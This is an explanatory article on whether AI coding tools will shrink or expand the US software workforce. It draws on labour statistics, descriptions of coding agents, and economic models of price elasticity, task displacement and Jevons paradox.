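# Does automating coding tasks shrink or expand the software workforce?

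## What the software workforce is and what coding tools do

Software development is the work of deciding what a computer program should do, writing it, checking it and keeping it running. More than two million people in the United States do this for a living. Since 2022 they have had AI tools that write code, at first a few lines at a time and now whole features. People inside and outside the field disagree about whether it will need fewer or more workers.

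A tool that lets one developer do the work of two can lead an employer to halve its team or to ask the same team to build twice as much. If a company with ten developers has a fixed list of things to build, five of them can now finish it. If the list was always longer than ten people could get through, the company may keep all ten or hire an eleventh, since each developer now earns the company more than before. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, describe both outcomes and treat which one occurs as a question for data, since theory alone does not settle it. They add that people in other occupations may start doing AI-assisted coding themselves, which would move work out of the profession without reducing the total amount of it.

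### Who counts as a software worker

Labour statistics group workers by occupation, whereas AI tools take over individual tasks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an occupation as a set of tasks that employers pay people to perform. In software, these tasks include writing functions, tracking down bugs and asking customers what they meant. An AI tool can take over one of them, even the most visible one, and leave the occupation in place with a different mix of duties.

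US statistics split the people who make software into several occupations, most importantly programmers and developers. A programmer mainly writes code to someone else's specifications. A developer also works out what users need, designs the program and plans how its parts will fit together. This broader job pays more. *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a page of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook, gives 2025 median pay of $135,980 for developers and $100,390 for programmers.

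In practice the line between developers and programmers is blurry. The handbook says that some developers write the code themselves, and Crane and Soto think this greatly understates how much coding developers do. To group occupations by how much coding each involves, they used O*NET, a database of job duties sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Software developers scored fairly low because their O*NET task list is full of design work and client meetings. Crane and Soto overrode the score, partly because of what developers themselves report doing, and classed them as coders. Under this classification, code-writing AI affects one of the largest professional occupations in the country, whereas the official task list suggests that it mainly affects programmers, a small occupation.

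The software workforce is broader than either group. It includes everyone whose paid work is mainly to specify, write, test, review or maintain software, whatever their job title. Few of them work for companies that sell software as a product. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook, software publishers employ 10 percent of developers, compared with 11 percent in finance and insurance and 29 percent in computer systems design, an industry made up largely of contractors.

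No official statistic matches that definition exactly, and the three that come closest disagree. The Current Population Survey (CPS) asks a sample of households who works and in what occupation. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS) asks employers instead. The third statistic is the base for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections. The bureau's *Employment Projections Data Overview* describes how staff build that base chiefly from employer data and take the self-employed from the household survey. For 2025 it includes 1,905,400 developer and tester jobs. The household figures below come from the bureau's *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, and the employer figures come from its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

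| | Household survey (CPS), 2025 average | Employer survey (OEWS), May 2025 | Projections base, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | people | jobs | jobs |
| Self-employed | included | left out | added from CPS |
| Software developers | 2,254,000 | 1,687,890 | 1,717,800 |
| Software testers | 72,000 | 186,740 | 187,600 |

Self-employment can explain little of the gap between the household and employer surveys. The projections base includes the self-employed and still has only about 30,000 more developers than the employer survey, while the household survey has some 566,000 more. The household survey also has fewer than half as many testers as the employer survey, and adding the self-employed cannot lower a count. The two surveys differ even more on programmers, with 381,000 in the household survey and 92,230 in the employer survey. Labelling is probably part of the cause, since a worker answering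 at home and a personnel office filling in a form may give the same job different names. But labelling cannot explain the whole gap, because the household total for all computer and mathematical occupations is also higher, at 6.7 million against 5.3 million.

Neither survey is ideal for tracking changes from year to year. The employer survey pools answers from three years, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges limits its use for tracking trends. The household averages for 2025 leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, so the bureau warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years. The worst mistake is to mix the two surveys, because comparing a household count of programmers for one year with an employer count for another can make it look as if three-quarters of the jobs disappeared when they did not.

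### How a piece of software gets made

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers enter discount codes. Someone first has to decide how the codes should work, including whether a customer can combine two of them and what happens to the discount if the customer returns half the order. This step is called specification. On GitHub, a website where developers store code and coordinate their work, it usually takes place in an "issue", a written description of a task that the team discusses until it agrees on what to build.

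Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, lay out what typically follows:

1. A developer takes on the issue and opens a branch, a separate line of the code where changes do not disturb anyone else.
2. The developer writes and edits code, usually across several files, and records each bundle of related changes as a commit, with a short description. The team can reverse a commit later if it causes trouble.
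3. When the work is ready, the developer submits a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main program.
4. Other developers review the pull request. They read the code and may ask for alterations.
5. Once they are satisfied, someone merges the changes into the main program.
6. At some point the team packages the program as a release, with a version number and a list of what has changed.

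After release come upgrades and repairs, which occupy developers and testers for as long as the program stays in use.

Demirer and colleagues model these stages as a hierarchy in which lines of code combine into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on up to releases. Each step also requires review, coordination or design, so writing more code does not necessarily produce more released software. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the same work into three broader stages, which are deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. Projects move back and forth among these stages.

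### How much of the job is writing code

Software developers spend less of their time coding than outsiders tend to assume, though estimates vary widely. *Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019) reviewed existing research and found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, depending on the study. Its own data, 5,971 survey responses from developers at Microsoft, also showed little time going to development. Thomas Zimmermann, a co-author, said on a Microsoft Research podcast (2019) that developers spent 96 minutes writing code on a good day and 66 on a bad one, which is 20 and 14 percent of an eight-hour day.

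A later survey at the same company gave a lower figure for coding. In the summer of 2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025, *Time Warp*) asked Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the past five working days. Coding took about 11 percent of the week, meetings and other communication 12 percent, debugging 9 percent, designing systems 6 percent and reviewing other people's code 5 percent. The developers wanted to spend about 20 percent of their time coding. These numbers are rough because 484 of the 6,000 people invited responded, they estimated their own hours, and a security drive at the company may have distorted their week.

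Most of the variation between studies seems to come from how they define coding. *Time Warp* lists writing new features, debugging, writing tests and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) as separate activities. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several such surveys and puts coding's share at 11 to 16 percent when the categories are this narrow, and above 60 percent when "coding" also includes debugging and refactoring.

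Estimates of what AI will do to jobs depend heavily on how coding is defined. If coding takes up 11 percent of a 40-hour week, a tool that made it instantaneous and changed nothing else would free 4.4 hours, and a developer who spread them over the remaining work would get about 12 percent more done. If coding takes up 61 percent, the tool would free more than 24 hours, and output would rise to about two and a half times its previous level. The low figures understate how much work present tools can affect, because those tools also debug, refactor and run tests. The Microsoft figures also all predate these tools. By 2025 the median developer was spending two hours a day working with AI tools, according to a Google Cloud survey of about 5,000 people that *Knowledge Activation* cites. It is hard to say how much of that time the older surveys would have counted as coding, specification or review.

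### What the tools do

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools into three generations, which differ in how much of the work the tool does before a person looks at it.

Autocomplete came first. GitHub launched Copilot, the first such tool to spread widely, in June 2022. It runs inside the program where a developer writes code and suggests what might come next. At the online shop, a developer types a comment such as "check that the discount code has not expired", and the tool proposes a few lines that compare two dates. The developer accepts them, edits them or types something else. Autocomplete speeds up the writing of lines and leaves every later stage as it was. (Many developers also began pasting questions and code into chatbots such as ChatGPT from late 2022, a habit that Demirer and colleagues leave out of their scheme because chatbots have so many other uses.)

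Agents that work beside the developer, such as the well-known Claude Code and Cursor, appeared in early 2025. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. If asked to add a discount box to the checkout page, an agent might change the page, the price calculation and the order record, while the developer watches, corrects it and approves the edits. These agents can also write whole files and summarise changes for commits and pull requests, but the developer remains responsible for adding the result to the program.

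Agents that work alone followed within months. In May 2025 GitHub introduced one that a developer can assign to an issue as they would a colleague. Given the discount-code issue, the agent starts its own computer in the cloud, writes and tests the code, prepares a draft pull request and notifies the developer, who may have been working on something else. The developer then reviews the work and merges it, sends it back or discards it.

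The boundary between the two kinds of agent has blurred, because a developer can use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex either way, supervising a delicate change closely and handing over a routine one entirely. Demirer and colleagues' model makes a more durable distinction between partial automation, where a person must review the AI's output before it is useful, and full automation, where nobody needs to review it. In their model, agents working alone may fully automate some stages up to the pull request, but no current tool operates in the last two stages, assembling projects and issuing releases.

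### What "shrink" can mean

People who argue about whether AI will shrink the software workforce often mean different things by "shrink." They may mean that fewer people will work in software than do today. They may mean that fewer people will work in software than would have without AI, even if the total goes up. Or they may mean that each worker will get fewer hours or less pay.

These measures can differ widely. Suppose a country has 100 developers today and would have 130 in five years without AI. With AI, it has 110, each working 15 percent fewer hours. The workforce has grown by 10 percent, but it is about 15 percent smaller than it would have been without AI, and total paid hours are 6.5 percent lower than today.

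Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Comparing the workforce with its past size requires only a consistent count. Comparing it with what would have happened without the change requires a counterfactual estimate of employment, which always rests on assumptions. Crane and Soto assumed that coders would have remained a constant share of each industry's employment as industries grew and declined. Headcounts can't show changes in hours worked. The employer survey counts full-time and part-time jobs alike, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes, so the total would not change if every developer in the country went from five days a week to four.

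Much of the public dispute comes from switching between these meanings. Crane and Soto found that the number of coders kept rising after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but much more slowly than before, which they call a sharp deceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same study as evidence that AI has not replaced software engineers. Both descriptions are accurate. Continued growth refutes the claim that there are already fewer coders than in 2022, but it doesn't show whether there would have been more without AI.

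## How automating tasks can raise or lower employment

Estimating how many developers there would have been without AI requires a theory of how a labour-saving tool changes the demand for labour. Economists usually start from the model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018). It treats production as a range of tasks, ordered by how large an advantage people have over machines. Machines do the tasks below some point in the range, and people do the rest.

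### Tasks lost and tasks gained

For the online shop that wants discount codes at its checkout, writing boilerplate, the routine code that almost every web page needs, is near the bottom of the range of tasks. Writing tests and fixing simple bugs are a little higher, and deciding whether a customer may combine two codes is near the top.

Automation moves the dividing point up. When a coding agent starts writing the tests, the shop pays for fewer human hours per feature. This is the displacement effect. The feature also gets cheaper, so the shop may order more features, and each one needs somebody to specify it, review it and keep it running. This is the productivity effect, and its size depends on how much money the agent saves. An agent that costs nearly as much as the developer it replaces still eliminates the developer's hours but frees almost no money for more features.

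New tasks can also appear at the top of the range. For example, someone now has to write instructions precise enough for an agent to follow. This takes 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), which applies the framework to software. If people do such tasks better than machines, demand for labour rises, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. New tasks in their model make production more efficient, so an hour spent looking for an agent's mistakes is better subtracted from the time the agent saved than counted as a new task.

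In the model, automation partly limits itself because it makes producing with labour cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages firms to create new tasks. But if machines are cheap enough relative to wages, every task is eventually automated. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used industry data to study why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They attributed the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

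Their framework covers labour as a whole, so predicting employment in a single occupation requires a narrower calculation. For example, a shop that saves money on software may spend it on warehouse staff, which helps workers in general but not developers.

### The break-even elasticity

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives the simplest model of how automation affects employment. In it, A is output per worker, w is the wage and p is the price of the product. If labour is the only cost and competition makes firms pass on all their savings, then p = w/A. Buyers want a quantity D(p), and producing it takes L = D(p)/A workers. Doubling A halves both the labour needed per unit and the price, so employment grows only if the lower price more than doubles sales.

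How much sales respond is the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. With a constant elasticity and fixed wages, a rise in productivity by the factor A multiplies sales by A^e and divides the labour per unit by A. Employment therefore changes by the factor

A^(e − 1)

which is above one when e is above one, and below one when e is below one.

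Suppose AI tools let each developer produce 50 percent more, so that A is 1.5 and the price falls by a third. At an elasticity of 0.5, buyers purchase 22 percent more software and employment falls by 18 percent. At an elasticity of 1, they purchase 50 percent more and employment does not change. At an elasticity of 1.5, they purchase 84 percent more and employment rises by 22 percent.

A 50 percent gain is on the high side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts typical gains from general-purpose AI across many kinds of job at 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most experiments at real workplaces. Gains of 15 to 30 percent would raise employment by 7 to 14 percent at an elasticity of 1.5, and lower it by 7 to 12 percent at 0.5. These figures may be too large, because the studies measure particular tasks, while A stands for finished output over the whole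 job, including the meetings and reviews that a coding tool may not speed up.

The formula also assumes that technology makes workers more productive without fully replacing them. Bessen defends this by arguing that complete replacement has been rare. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) instead simulates a labour market where AI can fill whole positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts job growth, human unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, more through reduced hiring than through layoffs. The rise was only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and indistinguishable from zero at 8. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case, but it mostly filled new positions when demand was very elastic and took existing ones when demand was less elastic. These simulated results are not forecasts, but they show that an elasticity above one does not guarantee more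 work for people if AI can do the extra work.

### When labour is only part of the cost

Software firms also pay for servers, licences, offices and sales. If developers' labour makes up half the cost of a product and the other half stays fixed, a 50 percent productivity gain lowers the price from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/1.5, or about 0.83. The price falls by a sixth, instead of the third it would fall if labour were the only cost, but the labour needed for each unit still falls by a third.

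| Price elasticity of demand | Employment change, labour is all of cost | Employment change, labour is half of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18% | −27% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −20% |
| 1.5 | +22% | −12% |
| 2.0 | +50% | −4% |
| 2.5 | +84% | +5% |

The break-even elasticity is now about 2.2, and it rises with the size of the productivity gain because the price can never fall below the half that covers costs other than labour. It would be 2.4 if output per developer doubled and 3.9 if it rose tenfold. An industry could therefore add developers as its tools first improve and shed them as the tools improve further, even if buyers' sensitivity to price stayed the same.

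*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* lists four costs of AI-assisted development for an employer: the tools, the time spent writing specifications, the time senior developers spend checking suggestions, and the rework when defects get through. Only the tools are a non-labour cost. The other three are human hours, so they lower A in the formula. For heavy use of agents, the paper puts tool costs at $500 to $2,000 per developer per month, and the top of that range is about 18 percent of median US developer pay. If labour were the only other cost, tool costs at the top of the range would shrink the price cut from a third to a little over a fifth and raise the break-even elasticity from 1 to about 1.7.

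*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models an effect that works in the other direction. In its model, developers make software from labour and existing software, so better and more varied software makes the next program cheaper to build. To the extent that the "other half" of the cost is itself software, it would get cheaper too, and break-even would move back towards one.

### Prices, wages and other sources of demand

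Firms may keep part of the saving as profit. If they keep half of it, the price falls by a sixth, and the employment figures match those in the right-hand column of the table. How much they can keep depends on competition. A contractor bidding against ten others will probably have to pass most of the saving on to customers, while a company whose customers can't easily leave may pass on very little. Many developers build systems that their employer uses and never sells. For these systems, the relevant price is the project's cost to the employer, who gets the whole saving and decides whether to spend it on more projects.

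Wages will not stay fixed either. The employment factor then becomes A^(e − 1) × w^(−e), where w is the new wage divided by the old one. Suppose demand is elastic enough to add 22 percent to employment at fixed wages, but experienced developers are scarce and their pay rises by 20 percent. Software then gets only a fifth cheaper, and employment falls by 7 percent. Falling pay reduces job losses. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent pay cut would reduce the loss from 18 percent to 14. Headcount can therefore change little even when demand for developers changes a lot, if most of the change shows up in pay.

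Demand also grows for reasons unrelated to price, such as richer customers or new regulations. At an elasticity of 0.5, if demand grew 4 percent a year for such reasons, headcount would return to its old level in a little over five years, but it would still be 18 percent lower than it would have been without the tools.

This makes elasticity hard to infer from growth. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, estimates that the real output of software has grown by about 9.3 percent a year, compared with 6.0 percent a year for output per developer since 2022. Output has grown faster than productivity, so employment has risen. Bessen takes this as a sign of elastic demand, and counts lower prices, better quality and new products among the ways technology raises demand. That is a reasonable way to think about the total effect of technology, but it is broader than the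 e in the formula. The growth rates don't show how much of the 9.3 percent would have happened at constant prices.

### Why the elasticity does not stay put

In a 2019 chapter, Bessen explains why the same kind of improvement can create jobs in one decade and destroy them in another. Buyers have many possible uses for a product, some worth a great deal and some very little, and they buy it for every use worth more than the price.

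A hypothetical company has a hundred possible software projects, worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $100,000. If each project costs $80,000, the company builds the 20 worth more than that. A 50 percent productivity gain cuts the cost to about $53,300, so the company builds 47. Each project takes a third less labour, but total labour rises by 57 percent. If projects had initially cost $30,000, the company would already have been building 70. The same gain would raise that to 80, and total labour would fall by 24 percent.

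Employment in US cotton textiles first grew and then fell as automation advanced. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had about as much cloth as they wanted. Broadwoven textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though trade accounts for some of that loss.

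People disagree about how much unmet demand there is for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that as development gets cheaper, the practical limit moves from what is technically feasible to the further purposes for which software is worth building. It leaves open whether demand will grow more than in proportion to the fall in cost. Crane and Soto think elastic demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. Employment could therefore fall for a few years and then recover without any change in the technology.

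### Splitting a change in headcount into its parts

The elasticity formula treats all developers as alike. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, use a piece of accounting that separates them by role and seniority. For each group of workers in a firm,

L = m × T / a

where L is the labour the firm needs from the group, T is the firm's total volume of software tasks, m is the share of those tasks that goes to the group, and a is the number of tasks one worker in the group completes. In logarithms, the change in L is the change in T plus the change in m minus the change in a. Raymond and Dillon call these three parts scale, task reallocation and productivity.

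Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a year and each worker completes 10. Junior developers handle 40 percent of the tasks and senior developers 60 percent, so the firm needs 40 juniors and 60 seniors. It then adopts a coding assistant. Each worker now completes 12.5 tasks a year, and the firm takes on 1,250. Seniors use the assistant for small jobs they used to give to juniors, which cuts the juniors' share of tasks to 30 percent. The firm now needs 30 juniors and 70 seniors. Total headcount is still 100 because the number of tasks and output per worker both rose by 25 percent, but the firm has a quarter fewer junior jobs.

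An outside researcher would see only the 40 becoming 30 and the 60 becoming 70. Raymond and Dillon likewise observe employment and hiring at the firms they study, but not T, m or a. Comparing groups within a firm still helps, because T is the same for every group and drops out. If junior hiring falls relative to senior hiring, as it did in the most code-heavy roles they studied, the cause must be reallocation or productivity, but the comparison cannot show which. It also cannot separate gains a firm has already made from gains its managers expect, because both affect hiring.

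The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used on its own to predict anything. Elasticity affects T, which grows when cheaper development leads a firm to take on more projects. The shares cover only groups of people and add up to one, so work that an agent does alone has no separate share and is counted as higher productivity for whoever supervises the agent. Acemoglu and Restrepo would count it as displacement.

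A firm's T is also a poor guide to the market as a whole. A company that expands may be taking customers from a rival that then cuts staff, and people whom one firm doesn't hire may find work at another. Raymond and Dillon point out that these effects could make the market-wide result better or worse for workers than the result inside adopting firms.

### Where Jevons paradox fits

People who expect cheap code to create jobs often cite Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that using coal more efficiently increases total consumption. Many of his contemporaries hoped that more efficient engines would make Britain's coal last longer, which he called "wholly a confusion of ideas". Jevons reasoned that if a blast furnace needs less coal, iron gets cheaper and people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn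 more coal than the efficiency saves. In Scotland, coal used per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, while total coal consumption rose tenfold.

This is the elasticity condition with coal in place of labour, when e is above the break-even point. Jevons drew the same parallel. He thought that new machinery puts people out of work "for the moment", but that demand for the cheaper product eventually increases employment. He gave the example of seamstresses, whose wages had often risen with the sewing machine.

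Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, applied the idea to software soon after language models became useful for coding. He raised the possibility that if code gets cheap enough, demand for custom software might grow so much that employers want more engineers. Willison (2026) still called this a "hope" and advised caution about hearing it from GitLab, which hosts other firms' code and has a strong interest in there being more developers.

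The phrase "Jevons paradox" is a poor substitute for the calculation because it describes an outcome without giving the conditions for it. Jevons conceded that the result might not hold within a single branch of industry. He argued that coal use would still grow because progress in one branch stimulates the others, and nearly all of them burned coal. Developers have less of this protection because, although software is used everywhere, the money saved on it can just as well be spent on nurses or truck drivers.

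The coal story also leaves out substitutes for coal. The blogger davidsj objects in *Jevons Inversion* that the usual argument assumes the same people will do the additional work. Demand for software could grow tenfold with most of the growth going to agents, in which case the paradox would hold for computing power but not for developers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore adds a second condition to the requirement that demand for what the occupation produces be price-elastic. The elasticity of substitution between technology and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, must also be low.

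Some economists use the phrase for a different quantity. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) applies it to how people divide their time within a job. In the paper, a worker who gets better at a task spends more time on it only if the job's tasks can substitute for one another. If the job requires all of them, the worker spends less time on the improved task and more on the rest. Developers who write code faster may therefore spend less of their week coding, whether the profession is growing or shrinking.

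### The numbers that decide it

For software, the sign of the effect depends on a handful of quantities:

- how much more finished software each worker produces, as opposed to how much faster the code gets written;
- how much of the saving reaches buyers, after tool costs, other expenses and profit;
- how much more software they want at the lower price, and how many years that takes;
- how fast demand would have grown anyway;
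- which tasks stay with people, which new ones appear, and whether junior or senior workers get them;
- how far pay moves instead of headcount.

How buyers respond is probably the hardest of these to measure. Much software is never sold, so it has no market price, and nobody counts the projects that companies rejected as too expensive.

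## The case that the workforce will grow

People who expect more software jobs tend to believe the world wants far more software than it has been able to afford, and that making it will still take people. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, argues mainly from demand. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect people to buy much more software as it gets cheaper, but they argue mainly from which parts of the work AI can take over.

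### Bessen's argument from output

In March 2026, as new predictions of mass layoffs appeared every week, Bessen pointed out that the number of US software developers had just reached a record 2.5 million, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Bessen accepts that AI makes developers more productive, but argues that it is a mistake to assume the amount of software stays the same.

Automated testing, cloud computing and open-source software let developers produce more, and output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025. Total output rose even faster, so employment grew. Bessen finds it hard to see why "a mere 50 percent improvement" from AI would shrink employment.

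Measured productivity growth rose from 3.9 percent a year between 2003 and 2022 to 6.0 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, though Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive because the period is so short. Bessen compares these rates with growth in real software output of 9.3 percent a year. That figure exactly matches the average growth between 2003 and 2025 in the *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index* for software from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, so Bessen almost certainly used that series. Splitting the index at 2022 makes the comparison less favorable to the case that the workforce will grow.

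| Annual growth | 2003–2022 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real software output | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Output per developer | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Implied number of developers | 5.4% | 2.2% |

Output growth slowed as productivity growth rose, and the implied growth in headcount fell by more than half. Bessen's February count suggests that headcount has risen faster recently, but a single month is not comparable with annual averages. Newer output data are more favorable to the case for workforce growth. BEA's quarterly output index was 14 percent higher in early 2026 than a year before.

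### How BEA measures software output

The index covers what private businesses spend on software, adjusted for price changes. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of the agency's methods handbook, divides this spending into packaged software, custom software from outside contractors, and software that firms write for their own use. For the first two, BEA starts from the sellers' receipts. Nobody sells in-house software, so BEA adds up what it cost to make. It multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts by their wages, halves the result because it assumes they spend half their time on new software, and adds other costs. The index excludes software built into cars and appliances because BEA counts it as research and development.

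This method makes part of the productivity figure circular. If a bank hires 10 percent more programmers at the same wage, its measured in-house output rises by roughly 10 percent, whatever they produce. If AI lets the same programmers write twice as much, measured output barely changes. BEA also bases its price adjustment for in-house and custom software partly on programmers' wages, with an allowance for productivity taken mainly from a general productivity index.

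The in-house problem is limited. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* puts in-house software at $97 billion in 2024, a small part of all software investment. The details may also have changed, since BEA (2023) listed better measures of in-house software among that year's revisions.

Prices are a bigger source of doubt. In *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*, Fleming (2024) argues that the official index misses most of the fall in software prices. Fleming, a former chief economist of IBM, treats a company's IT department as a producer that combines its own staff with cloud services, bought software and free open-source code. The department does not sell its output, so Fleming estimates an internal price from what these inputs cost and how productively the department uses them. By this measure,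 prices fell by 6.4 percent a year between 2015 and 2021, compared with 2.0 percent in the official figures. The correction raises real growth in software spending between 2007 and 2021 from 9.0 to 13.4 percent a year.

### Why fast growth does not prove elastic demand

Productivity here is output divided by the number of developers, so output grows faster than productivity whenever the number of developers rises, whatever the reason. Bessen's comparison of the two therefore restates the growth in jobs without explaining it. An error in the price index would not change the comparison, because it shifts output and productivity by the same proportion, but it would affect estimates of how much of the growth came from lower prices.

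Between 2015 and 2021, BEA's output index grew by 11.6 percent a year. If the official price fall caused all of this growth, the price elasticity of demand was about 5.4. With Fleming's steeper price fall, the same spending bought 16.8 percent more software each year, and the elasticity was about 2.3. Either elasticity is easily high enough for cheaper software to create jobs. But nobody has measured how fast demand would have grown at constant prices. If it would have grown by 10 percent a year because of smartphones, cloud computing and richer customers, the elasticity is about 0.7 with official prices and 0.9 with Fleming's, and cheaper software would reduce employment in either case.

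The same difficulty arises in the years since ChatGPT's release. BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* for software was 89.1 in both 2022 and 2023 and 89.8 in 2024, so official prices did not fall while measured productivity growth was speeding up. Real software investment still grew by about 7 percent in each of the two years. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, prices fell by about 3 percent and investment grew by 11 percent.

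Perhaps the index missed real price cuts in 2023 and 2024, or sellers kept the savings. Better and newer products may also have attracted buyers without a change in price, but these figures can't separate that effect from growth that would have happened anyway.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen's optimism rests on the history of other industries as well as two decades of software data. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) used two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries to ask why employment rose alongside automation for so long and later fell. The change came from demand, not faster automation. In a summary for general readers, Bessen notes that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in both phases. Demand was far from satisfied in the early nineteenth century, when the average adult owned one set of clothing.

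Bessen gives rough estimates of the price elasticity near the beginning and end of each industry's record:

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Steel shows how far employment can fall once demand is inelastic. The primary steel industry had over 500,000 production workers in 1958 and 100,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the loss.

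These estimates come from Bessen's model of buyers who pay for every use worth more than the price p. The elasticity is then

e = p × f(p) / (1 − F(p))

where 1 − F(p) is the share of uses worth more than the price, which people already buy for, and f(p) is the density of uses worth almost exactly the price, which a small price cut would add. Bessen proves that for several common distributions of value, including the normal and lognormal, demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it.

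For the hypothetical company whose hundred projects are worth $1,000 to $100,000, the formula reduces to p / (100,000 − p). The elasticity is 4 when a project costs $80,000, 1 at $50,000 and 0.43 at $30,000. If labour is the only cost and projects start at $80,000, employment grows until productivity has risen by 60 percent, which brings the cost down to $50,000, and then declines. When productivity has quadrupled, the company builds 80 projects instead of 20 with the same number of developers as at the start. Further gains reduce employment below that starting level.

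The model fits the three industries closely, but Bessen fitted it after the fact, and it leaves out new products and competing goods. Bessen also says that markets for AI-assisted products may not resemble those for cloth or steel. The reasoning still applies to software, where job growth would end if people no longer wanted new or improved software, or if software could be made with no human labour. Bessen expects neither soon, because people still have to design new products and check that the software does what the design requires. The 2019 analysis covered only the next ten or twenty years, partly because rapid cost cuts could use up the unmet demand.

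The amount of unmet demand for software therefore matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if there is a ceiling, "we are nowhere near it". They argue that mechanised farming shed workers because people can eat only so many calories, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold and people now use AI to make small one-off tools that were never worth building before. They concede that consumer apps compete for limited attention, and expect more room for growth in business software.

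Companies that had insisted on custom payroll programs in the 1960s were buying standard packages by the 1980s, although their needs had not become simpler. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, attributed the change to cheaper computers. A company that paid $2 million for a computer could justify another $250,000 for a program that fitted its habits, but the buyer of a $50,000 machine could not, and changed its habits to suit the package. If Brooks is right, AI that makes custom software cheap could bring some of it back. That would mean more programs for the same task, and more work for the people who specify and maintain them.

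### Deciding, executing and delivering

More software creates more jobs only if people still do a good part of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They think AI has already compressed most of the execution layer, which covers design and implementation. Deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code, the business and the conditions in which the program runs, and that understanding takes a long time to acquire.

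If execution no longer holds projects up, a coding agent that worked instantly and never made a mistake would change little. The main evidence offered for this view is Demirer and colleagues' finding that agents increased the amount of code developers wrote far more than the number of releases. Further evidence comes from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, in which 19 percent of requests were for help understanding existing code and 13 percent were for new code. The developers volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical.

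If demand is also elastic, employers need more people to decide and deliver. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of them to work in ordinary companies rather than at technology firms. They reject the idea that lawyers, for example, will build their own legal software. FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL (programming languages from the 1950s to the 1970s) raised similar hopes, but in their view the obstacle was the judgment needed to make good decisions and stand behind them, not the syntax. They hold this view less firmly than the rest, and allow that the difference "may be semantic", since either way people will spend more time getting computers to do new things. But the difference affects the size of the software workforce, which doesn't include a lawyer who spends an afternoon a week building tools.

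### Brooks's two kinds of difficulty

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Brooks to explain why deciding what to build resists automation. Brooks divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day, and essential ones, which belong to the software itself. In the online shop, remembering how a programming language compares two dates is an accidental difficulty. Working out what happens to a discount when a customer returns half the order is an essential one, and would be just as hard in any language. Programs must also fit tax rules and other companies' systems, which follow no common logic because different people designed them, and must change whenever those do.

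Brooks thought that the major past advances had removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which let programmers write something closer to ordinary notation than to machine instructions, had raised productivity at least fivefold. But each such advance leaves less accidental work to remove. If accidental work takes up a share s of all effort, eliminating it multiplies output by at most 1 / (1 − s). Eliminating half the work doubles output, and a tenfold gain is possible only if at least nine-tenths of the work is accidental, which Brooks doubted.

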